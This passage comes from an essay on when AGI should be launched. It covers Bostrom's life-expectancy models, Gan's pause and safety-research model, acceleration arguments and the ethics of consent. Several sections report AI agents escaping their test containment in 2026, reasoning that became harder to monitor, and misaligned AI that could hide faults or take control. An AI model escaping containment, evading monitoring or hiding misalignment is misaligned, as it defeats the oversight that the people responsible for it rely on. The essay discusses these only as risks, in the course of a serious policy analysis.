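One commenter on the paper pointed out that the launch-or-never model would also justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. In the model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, and Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population killed. The commenter thought almost everyone would find the deal horrible, and argued that the gamble with extinction is even worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

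Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, so he built others. He also argued that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. A lottery also produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some people think is bad in itself, even when everyone has the same chance.

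The later models don't fully resolve the objection. Allowing for the diminishing value of extra years lowers the launch-or-never limit only to 93%, as calculated above, and launching at a risk of 20% or more is still optimal under several of the more complicated models. The commenter made the same point in reply. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is a more promising answer, but it doesn't clearly favour a launch. A company that launches a system it believes has a 20% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. If the distinction matters, a calculation of life expectancy can't settle whether the launch is right.

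Häggström objects that the models count people's well-being but mostly ignore what they want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, and people do accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits. But many people also want their children to grow up or humanity to continue, and the main models give these wishes no weight. When another commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he was not endorsing the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that its implications were worth working out because it might be part of a more plausible combination of views.

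He also repeated that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. The models leave out consent, future generations and the ways a real pause could go wrong. They also treat the date as a single planner's choice.

### Would success bring such long lives?

Several commenters doubted that a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years. A few powerful people might control the AI and keep its benefits for themselves, or the AI might obey its owners and still fail to stop ageing.

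The launch-or-never result holds even with quite a lot of this doubt. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40 years. Life expectancy after such a launch is still 176 years, so launching beats never launching as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 77%. The timing results hold up less well when the gain is certain but small. If AGI gave people 60 years instead of 40, the three waits in the basic model would rise from eight months to about 11 years, from 9.4 years to about 19.5, and from nothing to 74 years.

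Raising life expectancy after AGI from 1,400 years to infinity would shorten the 9.4-year wait only to 9.1 years, because having more life to gain also makes it more important that the launch succeeds. Another commenter called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary and wrongly claimed that a million years would have made an immediate launch optimal in the model in nearly every case.

More seriously, Bostrom omits outcomes worse than death. He gives life after a successful launch a positive value and treats extinction as the only failure. One commenter argued that a few people in control of an AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that life lasted as long as the good one and was equally far below zero in value, each percentage point of its probability would cancel one percentage point of the probability of success. A launch with a 30% chance of the good life and a 30% chance of the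 bad one would then be worse than no launch.

Others thought Bostrom had neglected ways of living longer without AGI. He examines what would happen if death rates fell for other reasons, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. One suggestion was cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait for AGI worthwhile. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them and that progress against ageing had been slow.

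### Can anyone know the rate of safety progress?

The formula needs a single number for how fast the risk falls, and nobody has measured it. Bostrom doesn't claim to know it, so he tries a wide range of values, lets the rate change over time and adds tests. But in each calculation, the planner knows in advance how quickly safety work will reduce the risk. The rate also depends partly on people's decisions, such as how many researchers they hire and whether developers give those researchers access to the strongest systems.

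Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by either 10% or 1% a year. The basic model recommends waiting 9.4 years in the first case and launching immediately in the second. Launching immediately when the rate is 10% loses about 210 years of life expectancy compared with the best plan, while waiting 9.4 years when the rate is 1% loses about 88. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely, and can't learn which is right along the way, should wait 6.7 years.

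## Would waiting make AGI safer?

Waiting makes AGI safer only if safety research removes more danger in the meantime than the delay adds. Waiting keeps existing AI systems in use for longer and delays a superintelligence that might help prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous technology is in use. Nuclear weapons carry a state risk, because a war could start in any year that countries keep them. Step risk comes from each advance to a more powerful technology, such as switching on an AI stronger than any yet tested. The economist Li Gan compares the two to the dangers of a climb in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Each day spent high on the mountain is dangerous, and so is each stretch of the route. Climbers who go half as fast spend twice as many days there and still have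 to climb every stretch.

Suppose a company improves its AI in ten steps, one a month. Using the AI carries a hazard of 1% a month (the state risk), and each step adds 3% (the step risk). The total hazard is then 40%, with 10% from the months and 30% from the steps. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which here is 33%. If the company takes one step every two months instead, the state risk doubles to 20% and the step risk stays at 30%. The total hazard rises to 50% and the probability of catastrophe to 39%. The slower schedule is safer only if the extra ten months of safety research cut that total hazard by more than a fifth.

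The general formula, before counting any safety research, is

H = ∫ [h(F)/v(F) + k(F)] dF.

F is the AI's capability, v is how fast it is rising, h is the hazard per month at that level (state risk), and k is the hazard per unit of progress (step risk). Speed appears only in the first term. A complete pause stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

### Could faster progress lower the total risk?

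In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Their simplest model includes only state risk, the risk humanity faces for as long as it stays at a given level of technology. Humanity passes through these levels in a fixed order, each with its own hazard rate, and faster progress means less time at each one.

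If later technology is safe enough, the total hazard is finite and acceleration reduces it. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and acceleration doesn't make it more likely. Stopping for ever also leads to catastrophe in this model, because even a small constant hazard makes catastrophe certain given enough time. At 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 690 years.

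Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect later technology to be safer because people will be richer and so, as in Jones's models, willing to give up more for safety. In their model, the hazard rate rises at first as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as people pay to control them. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have used it to describe pollution. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in the model only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is above 1.

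The gain from acceleration can be small. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. The gain is this small because the hazard at the time is only about 0.1% a year. By comparison, if launching AGI carried a 20% risk and each year of safety work cut the remaining risk by a tenth, ten years of work would lower it by 13 percentage points. The two cases are not strictly comparable, because the leap advances safety technology along with everything else, and accelerating AGI alone might not.

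### Where the argument fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their basic result requires a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the danger speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety policy improves at its own pace, however fast technology advances. The hazard at time t is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x, which policy controls, falls as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. A push for AGI could easily be unbalanced in this way, since training models faster doesn't make parliaments pass laws faster.

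Step risk also weakens the argument. Slides from a January 2025 talk by the same authors give the example of a virology laboratory at the frontier of its field. Suppose the step hazard per month is proportional to v^ζ, where v is again the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the number of months needed for the same progress and multiplies the hazard in each month by 2^ζ, so the total step risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). It stays the same if ζ is 1, rises by 41% if ζ is 1.5, and falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5. A value above 1 seems plausible for AI if developers who hurry start the next model before they understand the last one.

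Good policy could still make acceleration safer when ζ is somewhat above 1, because faster progress gives a government more reason to spend on safety. But this part of the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new viruses, which protects people from every laboratory in the area. Protective equipment doesn't fit this assumption, because each laboratory has to buy its own. AI safety includes both kinds of measure. A better training method might work for many models, while each new model needs its own tests.

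They also assume that governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety, but they cite other researchers who think real governments fall far short of that. Wealth also doesn't always make a country careful, because a country that fears a rival may take large risks however rich it is.

The argument doesn't support opposing all regulation. One of the main ways growth lowers risk in the model is by bringing strict rules sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner name Andreessen's manifesto as an example of a view their paper doesn't justify.

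They have since rewritten the paper, and in the December 2025 version they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". That counts against stopping technology permanently, but it doesn't show whether AI is now moving slower or faster than the safest rate. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business site, treats the new version as proof that slowing down usually increases the danger. But 2PM also quotes a passage from the paper explaining that faster growth raises step risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. In that case, there can be a pace beyond which going faster makes catastrophe more likely.

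McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests a simpler test, which is whether the risk from AI is large compared with all other existential risks combined. If it is, delay will tend to lower the total risk, even though it prolongs other risks that a superintelligence could reduce. The Metaculus forecasts that Growiec and Prettner cite leave about 2 percentage points of extinction risk from causes other than AI between now and 2100, or roughly 0.03 points a year. If launching AGI carried a 5% risk, waiting a year would lower the total risk as long as safety work cut that 5% to below about 4.97%.

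This is a very low bar, though it would be higher if narrower AI systems made engineered pandemics more likely. It also counts only extinction. If we also count the ordinary deaths during the wait, Bostrom's timing formula shows that each year of safety work must achieve far more to justify waiting.

### Gan's model of safety research

Gan puts both kinds of danger into a model of an AI company that must divide its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model. The hazard rate is

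(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which does not necessarily mean extinction. The scenario runs from when an AI can do all of a company's software engineering to when an AI outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and it uses 50% of that power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety.

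The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. The rate of safety progress has an even weaker basis. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessments, with a government limit on each company's risk, would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan models that system as a one-year pause at the start and calculates that, for the pause to have this effect, safety research must remove 8.3% of the remaining danger every month, or 64% in a year.

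That is much faster than the 10% a year in many of Bostrom's examples. The table uses Gan's formula to show how much a one-year pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe at each rate, if the company spent its usual 5% on safety and then resumed its original pace.

| Probability at full speed | After the pause, if safety work removes 64% a year | After the pause, if it removes 10% a year |
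|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 72% |
| 25% | 10% | 23% |
| 10% | 4% | 9% |

A year's delay reduces the probability of catastrophe by Δp. If the starting risk is 75%, Δp is 35 percentage points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one. Gan's main results depend on the faster rate or one close to it.

In the policy with the best-known result, the company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original 18-month programme using one-eighth of the total. It puts the other seven-eighths into safety as well, and customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan compares this with cheaper versions:

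| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As fitted | 75% | None |
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% of fitted | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As fitted | 2% | 13% |
| A year of safety work, then the usual 5% to safety | As fitted | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% to safety | As fitted | 8% | 4.1% |

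Thirty months without service causes a loss of only 13% because computing power and the quality of AI grow so fast that five years of services at full speed are worth nearly 14 times as much as the first two years. The figure doesn't count anyone who would die because a cure came a year late.

The policy in the second row is designed to keep the danger at or below about 5% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the 5% limit allows. At the fitted productivity, a company that devoted everything to safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so a 57-fold reduction would take 17.2 months. The limit on delays allows 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

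### Why early months are worth most

Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months of development. At the start, the hazard at full speed is about 0.5% a month. At the end it is so high that another month at the same rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. A short pause changes the total hazard in two ways. It adds the state risk of the current model, w, for each month of waiting, and it produces knowledge that removes a share, m, of all the hazard still to come, A. A month of pause therefore saves

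m × A − w.

Early on, A is large and w is tiny. Towards the end, a pause makes things worse because w is large and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

| What the company does during the pause | Hazard saved by a month at the start | When pausing starts to add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its capability computing into safety | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
| Keeps safety at its usual share | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
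| Gives all its computing to customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who prefers to reach AGI quickly and pause afterwards, partly because researchers will learn faster from the real system. Gan tests that possibility. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to start a year-long pause is still the very beginning. If half of the early knowledge no longer works on the final models, the best start moves to month 2.1. If both are true, it moves to month 9.2, but pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately.

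The bigger disagreement is over the risk of keeping a finished system. Bostrom's main models include no risk from an AGI that has been built but not launched. In Gan's model, the strongest AI is the most dangerous one to keep, whether or not development has stopped. A late pause is attractive only if people can contain a finished AGI while they study it.

In 2026, AI agents being tested reached external systems more than once, including in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were much weaker than an AGI, and none of the incidents was a catastrophe. But the incidents are good evidence that keeping an AI away from the public doesn't reduce its state risk to zero. That weakens the case for racing to AGI and pausing only after reaching it.

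### Does safety come from building and deploying?

Supporters of faster development often reply that people learn to make a technology safe by using it. Researchers can't study the faults of a system that doesn't exist, which is why Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023. Some faults also appear only when huge numbers of people use a system. If an AI does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, a laboratory that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of missing it. After three million conversations, the chance that it has happened at least once is 95%. Gan allows for this kind of learning with another guess, that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no computing power of its own because it comes from sources such as the study of models already in use.

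But a pause on building stronger models wouldn't stop anyone from learning from existing ones. In Gan's model, safety knowledge keeps growing at half its usual rate even when all computing power goes to customers. The argument supports deploying a reasonably safe system and studying it carefully. It supports building the next one only once researchers have learned most of what they can from the current one, or if they would learn much more from the next.

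Learning from accidents also requires that people survive them, notice them and have time to correct the fault. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study each crash before the next one. If an AI took control permanently, nobody could use the lesson. Millions of harmless conversations also would not rule out the hidden misalignment that Häggström warns about. So although deployment is a good way to find frequent, visible faults, it is a poor way to rule out the rare ones that would matter most.

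### Stored-up computing power

Chipmakers might keep producing chips during a pause. When the pause ended, developers could use the added computing power to advance much faster than before. McAleese lists this "hardware overhang" among the factors that could increase AI risk, and Gan notes that Bostrom and the AI Futures Project also worry about it.

In Gan's scenario, a company that paused for a year at the start and then returned to its old division of computing power would finish only 5.2 months late. Just after the pause, it would advance twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without one, and near the end it would still be about 35% faster.

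The faster catch-up isn't always harmful, because the company spends less time with its most dangerous models. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a one-year pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. Pausing after month 12.8 or slowing down without pausing would raise the probability. One slowdown rule, which limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, would add 5.4 percentage points.

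This benefit can disappear if rushing makes each step more dangerous. Suppose the step hazard per month rises with the square of the speed. Near the end of development, each unit of progress would then carry 35% more step risk than without the pause. Five extra months of ordinary safety work would cut that risk by 36% at Gan's fitted productivity, which slightly more than makes up for the rush. If safety work removed only 10% of the danger a year, they would cut it by less than 5%, and the last stretch would be more dangerous than without a pause.

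A company could avoid the jump by using the extra computing power for something else. If it spends the pause on safety research and then keeps to its original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15% in Gan's scenario. The probability falls only to 20% in a similar case where the company starts the pause six weeks later and then returns to its full share of capability research. The overhang cancels a small part of the benefit when the pause is productive. The overhang might also be smaller in reality than in the model, where computing power grows at the same rate whatever happens. If AI stopped improving for a year, customers might spend less on it, and companies would have less money for chips.

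### Evidence about safety research

Recent work by AI systems offers some hope that safety research could be very productive. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising strong models with weak ones, a group of Claude agents did far better than two human researchers, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to larger models. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues make a bolder claim in the title of their August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An alignment failure is a case in which an AI pursues something its developers didn't intend.

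If AI can do safety research reliably, a year of that research could soon achieve what once took many years. This makes a pause on capability research more valuable, because safety researchers could use the best available AI while capabilities stayed the same. Without a pause, the same AI would also speed up capability research. If it doubled the pace of both, safety researchers would have learned no more by the time each new model arrived than they would have without AI's help.

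Reducing known failures does not necessarily reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can correct only the failures they find, and the most dangerous ones may be the hardest to find, especially if a misaligned AI is doing the research.

Other evidence suggests that safety knowledge can go out of date. Developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, partly to catch plans it shouldn't be making. In *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that reasoning had become harder to monitor. A method that worked well on earlier models may therefore protect people less from later ones. In Gan's scenario, losing half of the early knowledge by the end of development reduces the benefit of an immediate one-year pause from 60 percentage points to 44. That is still a large benefit, but it again depends on safety research being highly productive.

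The incidents in which agents reached outside systems can support either side. Developers learned from them about faults in their tests and barriers, which they found by building real systems. But they learned this after the agents had got out, and they didn't need a model stronger than today's to discover that their containment was inadequate. They have plenty of work to do on containment before they build a stronger model.

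Developers could measure how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date, which Gan has to assume. Each time they trained a stronger model, they could plant faults in a copy of it, apply the previous model's safety methods unchanged, and publish the share of faults those methods still caught. Repeating the test over several models would show the rate, but not how likely a missed fault is to end in catastrophe.

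## Whose interests should count, and who should decide?

The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.75% of everyone alive. If AGI would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year causes as many deaths, on average, as a 0.75% risk of human extinction. Someone who counts only deaths among people alive today should therefore accept a one-year delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 16 months.

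Bostrom has also defended a very different trade-off between delay and risk. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that for a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

### Why the rates differ so much

The 16-month figure follows from the person-affecting view, and the 10-million-year figure follows from the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later.

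On both views, the question is how large a share of everything at stake a year's delay would lose. Suppose civilization could last another T years, all equally valuable, and a delay wastes one of them. The delay is then worth having if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than

1/T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only one in a billion to be worthwhile, so lowering it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. The formula gives the rate of 0.75 percentage points when T is about 133 years.

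Bostrom estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10^23 people, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. With digital minds instead of biological ones, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. Even a slight change in the probability of extinction still matters more than the date of settlement, because extinction would also lose the potential lives of every later second.

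In the same paper, Bostrom considered what would follow if only existing people counted. If none of them could live to see the settled galaxies, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which he ranked with disasters such as poverty and disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within their lifetimes below 1%, and the benefits to them might be enormous. Anyone who counted only existing people should therefore care about speed as well as safety. His 2026 paper develops that argument, so it is less of a reversal than it seemed to many readers.

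### Rates in between

Many people care about both the living and the future, and commenters in online debates about delaying AI have defended rates between the two extremes. One, who cares mostly about the long-term future, would accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year's delay. Most of that figure reflects the danger that a war, a pandemic or some other shock during a long delay would leave AI in worse hands. If only the deaths caused by a delay counted, the same commenter would accept 0.002 points. Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept 0.1 points, and guessed that society would endorse about 0.01. An advocate of speed put the common-sense rate closer to one point.

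| Basis for the rate | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay | Delay that one percentage point justifies |
|---|---|---|
| All future people, with a billion years to come | 0.0000001 points | 10 million years |
| Mostly the long-term future, ignoring outside shocks | 0.002 points | 500 years |
| A guess at what society would endorse | 0.01 points | 100 years |
| Mostly the long-term future, including outside shocks | 0.1 points | 10 years |
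| Deaths among people alive now | 0.75 points | 16 months |
| An advocate of speed's guess at common sense | 1 point | 1 year |

Often the choice of rate makes no difference. If launching AGI carries a 20% risk and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes two percentage points, enough to justify waiting at every rate in the table. If the risk is 5% and falls by only a hundredth each year, the first year of delay removes 0.05 points, which justifies waiting only at the three lowest rates. Ethics therefore matters most when the risk is fairly small or safety work is slow.

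The figure of 0.75 points also assumes that AGI would prevent every death. If AI medicine instead prevented half of them and gave each of those people ten more years, a year's delay would mean losing about 310 million years of life, while the present population would lose around 330 billion in an extinction. The rate would then fall to about 0.1 points, even if only people alive today count. Reaching 0.75 also requires assuming that people would live very long lives after AGI.

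One commenter objected that a society willing to accept a 1% risk of extinction for each year saved would probably be extinct within a century. The reply was that AGI arrives only once, so people wouldn't face the same gamble every year. That is right if a single launch decides the outcome, but each stronger model may bring a new danger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

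### Could AI successors make up the loss?

In 2025, Matthew Barnett questioned whether the impersonal view supports delay. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave nobody to build a civilization, but an AI that took over could build one itself, and the members of that civilization might have valuable lives. Since utilitarians are supposed to value well-being regardless of who has it, Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which supporters of delay rarely state. He accepts that there could be a utilitarian case for delay if, for example, AIs had no conscious experiences, but he thinks few people have made that case with evidence.

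The strength of this argument depends on k, the value of a future under AI control as a share of the value of one under human control. A year's delay is then worth having if

Δp × (1 − k) > 1/T.

With T at a billion years and k at 0.9, the delay has to lower the risk by only one in 100 million. Even with k at 0.999, one in a million is enough. Showing that AI lives would have some value therefore doesn't help Barnett much. He needs to make the stronger claim that there is no reason to expect an AI future to be worth less on average, and he does. He argues that the AIs' civilization might be far better or far worse than ours, and that nobody has much evidence either way.

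Critics replied that he was shifting the burden of proof, since it is a bold claim that the two futures have equal value. Some evidence also counts against that claim. An AI that killed eight billion people to get its way would have shown little concern for the well-being of others, which is a bad sign for any minds it later created. A future under human control could also include AIs with good lives, so the comparison is partly between AIs that people made carefully and AIs that escaped their control. These points don't prove that k is below 1, but together they make it hard to treat the uncertainty as evenly balanced.

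Other critics said they value humanity and would prefer it to survive. Barnett answers that this is a preference for a category, and that "human values" sounds less impartial if one substitutes "North American values". People can reasonably have such a preference, but he is right that anyone who relies on it is no longer just adding up well-being.

Barnett gives more weight to people alive today because he finds the far future so unclear. He thinks their interests favour speed if the risk of extinction is fairly low, such as below 15%. But that conclusion also requires that waiting do little to make AI safer. If the risk is 14% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay lowers it by 1.4 percentage points, nearly twice the reduction needed to offset that year's deaths among people alive today.

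### When does faster progress leave a lasting benefit?

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord imagines moving all of civilization one year ahead, including its science, wealth and moral standards. He argues that whether this does lasting good depends on when humanity ends. This is a gap in the common argument that faster progress will make everyone who comes later better off.

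If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, then humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains an extra year at the final quality. If the end comes from something humanity invents, faster progress may bring it forward by a year too. Humanity then loses a year and gets nothing in exchange. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and d the number of years by which progress advances. As Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, shows, the change in total value is roughly

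- (v₁ − v₀) × d if the end date is fixed
- −v₀ × d if the end date moves forward with progress.

If a year is worth 1 now and 10 at the end, a one-year advance gains 9 in the first case and loses 1 in the second. A delay does the reverse. Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future, which greatly affects the value of preventing extinction. If the future lasts a million years at an average value of 5, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 50,000.

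Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he isn't calling progress bad. He also allows that an advance could still help if it let humanity skip a year of danger, a possibility that Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop. Speeding up AGI alone would also differ from speeding up everything together.

The philosopher William MacAskill has questioned the model's assumption that value accrues year after year. If humanity instead has a fixed stock of resources to turn into good lives, even a permanent speed-up that brought humanity's end forward wouldn't change the total value.

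Ord's result does little to weaken the case for acceleration based on people alive now. A 70-year-old who gets a cure in time is better off even if humanity ends a year earlier in the distant future. But the result does count against a claim often added to strengthen that case, that the benefits of speed will keep accumulating for all later generations.

### Doubts about the distant future

It is reasonable to distrust a calculation that runs for a billion years, because people have a poor record of predicting the effects of their actions over even a few decades. The calculation also multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, so small errors in the probabilities can change the answer completely. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if only the present population counts, but 10 billion if one includes the 10^16 people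 who might live on Earth in future. He sympathizes with the larger calculation but now considers it an impractical detour, since an AI that might kill everyone alive is reason enough to worry.

High risks would also shorten the future to be protected. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about 550 years. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to lower the risk by 0.18 percentage points, which is much closer to the rate for people alive now than to Bostrom's. Anyone who expects an astronomically valuable future therefore needs some confidence that the risk will eventually fall.

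The best answer to these doubts is that the effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict. Most actions have consequences that fade or that later generations can correct, but as Ord points out, nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe. So even someone who knows very little about life in the year 5000 can know that extinction would prevent it.

These doubts are a good reason not to rely on the figure of 10 million years, but they don't justify returning to 0.75 points. Someone who cares only about the next thousand years, and weights them equally, would accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points.

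### The old, the ill and the poor

Even among people alive now, a single launch date can't suit everyone. Suppose launching AGI today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a year's delay would reduce that to 18%. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year has an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, but only a 74% chance of surviving both the wait and the later launch. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.07%, would improve their chances from 80% to 82% by waiting.

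Bostrom adds that people with poor lives have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. He notes that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries because they die younger, which gives them less time to wait. This argument assumes that the benefits reach poor people.

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view strengthens the case for speed, because the people who gain most from an early launch tend to be worse off already.

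How much this changes the best date depends on who counts as badly off. It might be people with few years left, which favours the old, or people who have lived only a few years so far, which favours the young. Bostrom rejects the second view by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he sees no reason to think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, and suggests that in rich countries people of around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because medicine will have more time to improve before younger people grow old.

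By contrast, a view he calls the "full cup" holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living well beyond 70 adds little. On this view, AGI offers less, since much of its promise lies in very long lives. The young also have the most to lose, because a failed launch could deprive them of the normal lifespan that the old have already had. The best date for AGI is therefore considerably later.

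Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who might have had to make decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

This is good evidence that life after 70 is valuable to the people living it, but it doesn't address the argument that favouring the young is fairer. Even if an extra decade would be just as valuable to an 85-year-old as to a 20-year-old, the 20-year-old could have a stronger claim to it because they have lived far fewer years. Giving priority to the worse off might even support caution. If priority goes to the people whose lives actually turn out worst, it should go to the children who would die in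 a failed launch ahead of people who die in old age during a delay.

### What people want

Häggström objects to leaving out people's wishes, and claims that they would refuse the gamble. In *Full speed ahead!*, he considers the reply that people are confused and would, on reflection, want what Bostrom's models recommend. He calls this paternalism, which he accepts in some cases, but not when it means offering people long lives at a high risk of killing them all.

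Bostrom accepts that what people say they want may differ from what is best for them as individuals, for example because they may have different beliefs about the risk. One part of his analysis includes concern for other living people, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, since the old love the young and the young love the old. Häggström replies that he also cares about future generations, and that nothing offsets their interests.

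People's behaviour gives mixed evidence. In one online debate, an advocate of speed argued that societies spend vast sums on health care and very little on preventing extinction, that governments run up debts, and that birth rates are falling, all of which suggests that most people care far more about the living than about the distant future. An opponent answered that people also spend very little on research into ageing, so the same reasoning would show that they don't much mind dying of old age. The advocate replied that much ordinary medicine treats the damage that ageing does. The exchange mainly shows that spending is weak evidence about a choice the public has never been offered.

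### Does launching AGI need consent?

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who proposes to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save the passengers five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The comparison is unfair to the companies in one way, because AI could bring much greater benefits than saving five minutes. But unlike the companies, the driver asks the people who would bear the risk. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery raises the same problem of consent, since a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life.

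Medical consent is hard to apply to decisions that affect everyone on the planet. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and most technological progress would end. Majority rule would expose some people to the danger without their agreement. Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent and asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

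Supporters of speed can ask why delaying AGI doesn't require consent too. If AGI would bring cures, the people who die waiting for it never agreed to wait. The usual answer is that disease kills them, whereas the developer would cause the harm from a failed launch. That answer works best for a company that chooses to wait. A government that bans AGI is actively stopping others, as it would be if it barred a dying patient from taking an experimental drug. But the patient risks only their own life, while launching AGI would put everyone at risk, much like adding the drug to the public water supply.

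A refusal is also easier to reverse than a launch. Voters who reject a launch this year can approve it next year, though too late for those who have died in the meantime, but nobody could reverse a launch that caused extinction.

A vote in which everyone chose between launching now and waiting a year could avoid the dispute, since a simple majority could decide without treating either option as the default. Häggström's proposal to require a solid majority for launching favours delay. The argument for that higher threshold has to be that failure is irreversible or that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them.

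A vote would still leave out young children and future generations, and healthy people would outnumber the dying. Bostrom describes how this could delay AGI endlessly. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, it may always suit them to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same reasons for waiting will have replaced them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

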